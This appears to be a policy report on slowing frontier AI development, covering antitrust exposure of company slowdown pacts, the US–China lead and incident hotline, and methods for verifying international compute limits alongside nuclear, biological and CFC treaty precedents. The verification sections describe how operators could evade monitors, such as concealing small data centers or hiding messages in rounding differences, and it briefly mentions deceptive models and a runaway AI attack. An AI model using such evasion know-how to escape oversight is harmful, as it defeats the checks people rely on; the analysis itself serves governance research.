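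The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that decides by itself to wait has made no agreement, so it is fairly safe. Companies that each hire the same auditor and let it trigger pauses have a better defence than companies that sign a contract with one another, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A formal pact is riskiest. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would try to prove the pact existed by citing the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating.

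The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they still have to show that the statements amount to an agreement to slow down.

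According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

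The companies may not need so much freedom from antitrust law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people in the debate assume. For example, sharing a way to detect deceptive models is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. A statute is the cleanest way to achieve an actual slowdown, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. That favours Amodei's proposed national law over his hope that companies will coordinate among themselves. Voluntary commitments like the White House Accord give weaker protection against antitrust claims because they do not compel anyone.

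### How far ahead the United States is

A national law would remove the race between American companies but not the race with China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates the gap at six months.

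These estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever companies are using internally. They also predate most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If American companies have sped up and Chinese ones have not, the lead has grown.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, make the lead less useful. Several leading Chinese companies release their models this way. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were about three months behind the frontier. Holding back an American model that can help with a serious cyberattack therefore protects people only until an open-weight model can do the same, unless software companies use the delay to fix weaknesses in their software.

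A government also cannot recall an open-weight model the way it can a hosted one. By July 2026 the Trump administration had pressured Anthropic to disable worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Export controls are Washington's main way to preserve the lead. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, though not consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share. If the controls slow Chinese developers, American ones can also slow down without losing their lead. That is a reason to keep the controls during safety talks, as Amodei wants, but they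 also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown.

### How China has responded

Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan would keep China short of chips during any slowdown. An agreement on those terms could leave China permanently in second place. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to a fear of losing the race.

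China may not be racing toward superintelligence in the way Washington assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, but a company's plan does not establish state policy. Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

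That visit produced the first practical step. Four days before Xi met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline.

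The hotline was not finished by mid-November. Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were still building direct channels for prompt warnings, as Sputnik's *美财政部长* (2026) reported. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff them or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

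A working hotline could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI's attack for a deliberate attack by the other. If the governments used it honestly, each would also learn about the other's accidents, which might make both more afraid of a disaster. But a hotline alone cannot support an agreement to slow down, because it would not show either side whether the other was secretly training a stronger model.

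### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and slows its companies to 75% of their full speed. If Chinese developers move at a fraction r of full American speed, the lead lasts 7/(r − 0.75) months. The slowdown delays American AI development by a quarter of that time.

| Chinese speed, relative to full American speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
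|---|---|---|
| 125% | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 28 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 47 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 140 months | 35 months |
| 75% or less | The lead never disappears | No limit |

If both countries have the same full speed, slowing down gains a total delay equal to the lead, however sharp the slowdown. A complete halt would use up the seven-month lead in seven months, while a mild slowdown would use it up over years. Trump is therefore right that slowing down uses up the lead, and Amodei is right that the lead can provide time for safety work.

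The speed of China's AI progress is the hardest number to estimate. Following is often easier than leading because a follower can copy what worked, which would put China nearer the top of the table. But if the leader slows down, the follower soon has less to copy. Chip shortages would also slow China down.

The United States would be unwise to use up its whole lead by slowing down. It would then face an equal rival with more dangerous models than today's. In the game between two countries, equal rivals are the most tempted to race. Keeping three months of the lead in reserve would allow about four months of delay. A single company has a smaller lead to use, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It can probably delay by weeks, or perhaps two months if customers and staff reward it for being careful.

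Four months is close to the estimated delay from Amodei's proposed waiting period, so the United States could probably adopt the rule without China's agreement and stay slightly ahead. Amodei also hopes for an extra year or two. Even one year would use up the entire American lead, and the United States could manage it alone only if export controls or other obstacles held China to about 90% of full American speed for nearly four years. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too.

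## Whether an international limit could be agreed in time and enforced

If the United States and China slowed down together, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have two jobs. They must confirm that a country's declared AI chips do only what the country says they do and make sure that it has no large hidden stock of chips, and no single check does both jobs well.

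| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | New chips going to an unapproved buyer | Chips sold before tracking began; sales through front companies | Usable now, but agencies lack money and staff |
| Location checks | A chip far from its declared site | Chips in transit or storage; what a chip is doing | About a year away |
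| Satellite images and power records | Sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | In use |
| Sensors and network taps | Secret training at a known site | Chips at unknown sites | Early tests |
| Records of training and use | False entries, if inspectors rerun the work | Work missing from the records | Partly tested |
| On-site inspectors | Undeclared equipment and tampering | Anything at sites they do not visit | Long precedent, but few inspectors know AI |
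| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that many people know about | A small, loyal or frightened team | Ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Hard to say from public evidence | In use |

### Following the chips

The best AI chips depend on very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data center. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

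Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced some of the smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asia.

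A location check could show when a chip is not where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but can make the chip seem closer only if someone has copied its secret key and answers from a computer near the server. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends this method, backed by physical inspections, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that it provides little information about chips in shipping or warehouses.

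The American chip industry's objection to mandatory chip tracking is hard to believe. Its trade association called tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but US Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying where their chips are.

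Avellar sees export controls as a trial run for an international agreement, since both depend on knowing where chips are and who is using them. The trial has not gone well so far. The American agency in charge has outdated technology and too little money, and the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

### Finding a hidden data center

A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency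 mine. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner deliberately concealed it.

How much a hidden site matters depends on where the limit is. Four of the eight proposals they compare set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, a hidden site would reach these ceilings in the following times:

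| H100 chips at the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

If the limit on training compute were 10²⁷ FLOP, anyone breaking it would need something like 100,000 chips running for four months, which would be very hard to hide. The MIRI draft agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which someone could exceed in the same time with a single container of chips, so the draft also bans small unmonitored clusters. A higher limit is far easier to enforce, but it lets companies build more dangerous models.

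### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data center would have to tell permitted work from secret training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to do this by measuring the electric current flowing into a single Nvidia chip. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work from recordings and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in several ways. But the program can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings it learns from, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording process closely.

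The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips, and nobody has yet shown that this works at full scale.

Another method is to rerun a sample of an operator's recorded work and see whether the results match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A dishonest operator could blame rounding for a false record, or hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can reproduce a trained model's output exactly if they know certain details of how it ran. The operator could then no longer blame rounding for a mismatch, at least when the work involves running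 a trained model.

Inspectors could look for work that never appears in the operator's records by monitoring a data center's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that stores a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic, which inspectors can later compare with the records. The device doesn't keep the text itself, so it protects customers' privacy and trade secrets. It would not directly stop secret training inside the building, but it would make the resulting model harder to get out.

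Chips could eventually report on themselves, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing chips may not be secure against a determined government. Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

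Until then, an agreement would depend heavily on what people disclose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. A large training project involves researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers who could report a violation. But employees in an authoritarian state take a much greater risk by speaking up, so these methods would probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones.

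There are few enough large data centers to inspect. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, although this was probably an undercount. The International Atomic Energy Agency already covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). If the rules had to cover data centers as small as 100 kilowatts, there would be 10,000 to 30,000 to inspect. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit, since arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

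### Why better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on compute works only if dangerous models need a lot of it, and better methods cut the amount needed by about two-thirds a year. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10²⁷ operations, which 100,000 chips can perform in four months. After about four years, 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in four months, at a site that satellites would probably not detect.

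Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if governments kept lowering the limit to compensate, the search for hidden sites would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would become more expensive but still work.

A developer can also gain capability without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, including giving a model more computing time to answer each question and training a small model to imitate a large one. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, 1% is 5 × 10²², half of what the MIRI draft would allow for further training.

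For people who want pacing instead of a pause, this erosion has some advantages. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Methods were also improving threefold a year, for combined growth of about 13-fold. If a fixed limit stopped the growth in compute but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress on this measure would continue at about 40% of its former speed. It might be slower still, because researchers use large training runs to discover better methods. A fixed limit would therefore substantially slow improvement in the best legal models without stopping it, but it would become less and less effective at preventing people with few chips from obtaining today's dangerous capabilities.

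### What made earlier agreements work or fail

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy failed because neither side would give up its advantage first. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations a world authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its weapons once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, insisted on keeping its veto, and was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. China could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the American lead and kept export controls in place.

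The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did better with a narrower bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted IAEA inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it and detect traces of it by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and high costs also discouraged countries from building them.

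Inspectors failed seriously in Iraq, where they checked declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme. After that programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA gained broader powers to look for undeclared activities in countries that consented. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it offers little guidance on how to restrain the strongest countries, which are the ones an AI limit would most need to restrain.

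The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bound the great powers, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The case supports the use of whistleblowers, but also shows how long a large workforce in a closed society can keep a secret. Like biological research, AI training uses equipment that can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, though large data centers are easier to see than the contents of a laboratory.

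The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded without inspectors. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were common in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air. They traced much of an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

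AI meets some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol. Advanced chips have even fewer producers than CFCs had, and large data centers are visible. Denying chips to countries outside the agreement would be a strong trade penalty, though it would hurt the United States very little, and China less as its own chip industry improved. But there is no cheap substitute for more capable models. Many businesses could manage with existing ones, but a company or army trying to overtake a rival could not. A promise to share the benefits of AI might make up for part of what they gave up.

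### How long agreements take

The time from first proposal to working controls has usually been long compared with the pace of AI.

| Subject | Early proposal | Agreement | First working controls | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International nuclear inspection | 1946 | 1957 | First IAEA inspection in 1962 | 16 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | First full inspection agreements in 1972 | 14 |
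| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972 | No inspectors | None |
| CFCs | 1983 | 1987 | Limits and national reporting from 1989 | 6 |
| Medium-range nuclear missiles | 1981 | 1987 | US and Soviet inspectors in 1988 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None | None | 13 so far |

If an AI limit took seven years to go from proposal to inspections, and better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, the limit would have to be about 2,200 times lower than first proposed to hold back the same capability. Several people at the leading companies expect recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, long before those inspections would begin.

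The talks on autonomous weapons show how negotiations in a large group can stall. The members of a UN convention on conventional weapons took up the subject in 2013. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the members did not settle whether the result would be binding. The convention's 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Three days after the decision, UN Secretary-General Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, Xinhua reported.

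Under a consensus rule, any one member can block an agreement that all the others support. Limits on weapons are also especially hard to verify, because inspectors can't easily check the software in every drone. A limit on large data centers would be easier to verify, so 13 years is probably too pessimistic an estimate for AI if only the countries that matter most have to agree.

### A faster agreement among a few powers

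The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best example of a limit agreed quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in ten days in Moscow, and it took effect less than three months later. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish them from earthquakes.

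Countries had discussed a test ban since 1954, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race. France and China did not sign, and the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more tests underground after the treaty than they had conducted in total before it.

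Technical preparation can also shorten the wait. Under the medium-range missile treaty, inspectors began work less than seven months after the leaders signed it. Up to thirty Americans then lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked the vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The United States and China could test sensors, exchange lists of data centers and train inspectors before agreeing on a limit.

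The quickest agreement on AI might be a temporary halt to very large training runs. To verify that a data center is off, inspectors need only confirm that it draws almost no power and that nobody has moved the chips, whereas to verify that it is running permitted work slowly, they have to know what every chip is doing. Gradual pacing may therefore be easier to accept but harder to verify than a short pause. However, companies often use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so they would need to move training to separate buildings or accept losing some of their service during a halt.

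An agreement like this would have gaps similar to the test ban's. Companies could still improve their methods, adapt existing models and use smaller sites. The agreement could lead to a broader one, but only if negotiators used the time it gave them to close those gaps.

### Punishing a powerful violator

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a country that breaks a treaty, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A powerful ally can also protect a small state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that countries have not demanded special inspections of a suspected violator when it had a great power's support. They suggest letting unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A country could still refuse to let the inspectors in, but an agreement could treat that refusal as a violation.

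For the United States and China, the most credible penalty is that the other side would start racing again. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 5 and a race between both 2. If a country has a probability d of catching a cheat in time to respond, cheating is worth

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d.

This is less than 4 when d is above one third. Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check. If each had only a 10% chance of success and they worked independently, at least one would succeed about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), which is above one third. In practice, a government that fooled one set of inspectors might fool others too, so the real chance would be lower.

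The required chance of detection also rises quickly with the value of a secret lead. If racing alone were worth 20 because it gave a decisive advantage, that chance would have to exceed 89%. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce before either side thinks one more training run could win the race.

Some researchers would use the chips themselves to enforce an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a system in which countries hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware and can shut it down by withholding the keys. This would give China a way to halt American violations, which it could not do by refusing to sell chips. But an error, a stolen key or a false accusation could shut down hospitals and banks that depended on AI, so few governments would accept the system without much more secure hardware. Requiring several countries to approve a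 shutdown would reduce that risk, but would also let a violator's allies block one.

Threatening military force is even less credible against a nuclear power. An attack on an American or Chinese data center could start a war, whose death toll would be far more certain than that of many of the AI risks the attack was meant to prevent. A limit on the leading powers therefore has to remain in their interest, and the inspectors' main job is to show each power that the limit still serves it.

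### How the limit could loosen

Bostrom's worry that a pause might never end is a reason to agree, before a limit begins, on how it will end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets out specific conditions under which it would end entirely because it had achieved its purpose. Most cover only how long the treaty lasts or how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence should be required to raise the limit. If the members could not agree on this, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began catching up.

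The evidence for raising a limit has to be hard to fake. In one series of safety tests that Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regime that had raised its limit after the first result would have acted too early. A period without accidents would not be enough evidence either.

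The members would also have to decide what happens to the limit when they disagree. If it expires unless everyone renews it, one country that wants to race can end it, but if it stays until everyone agrees to lift it, one country that benefits from the delay can make it permanent. A possible compromise is to schedule small increases in the limit in advance and let either the United States or China postpone one for six months at a time, provided it publishes the test results behind its decision. Either government could still postpone repeatedly, but it would have to defend each postponement.

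An AI agreement could borrow a procedure from the Montreal Protocol, whose members review the scientific evidence at least every four years and can adjust existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. AI would need reviews far more often, perhaps every six months, because better methods would let companies train more capable models under the same compute limit. Members would therefore have to consider lowering the limit at each review, as well as raising it.
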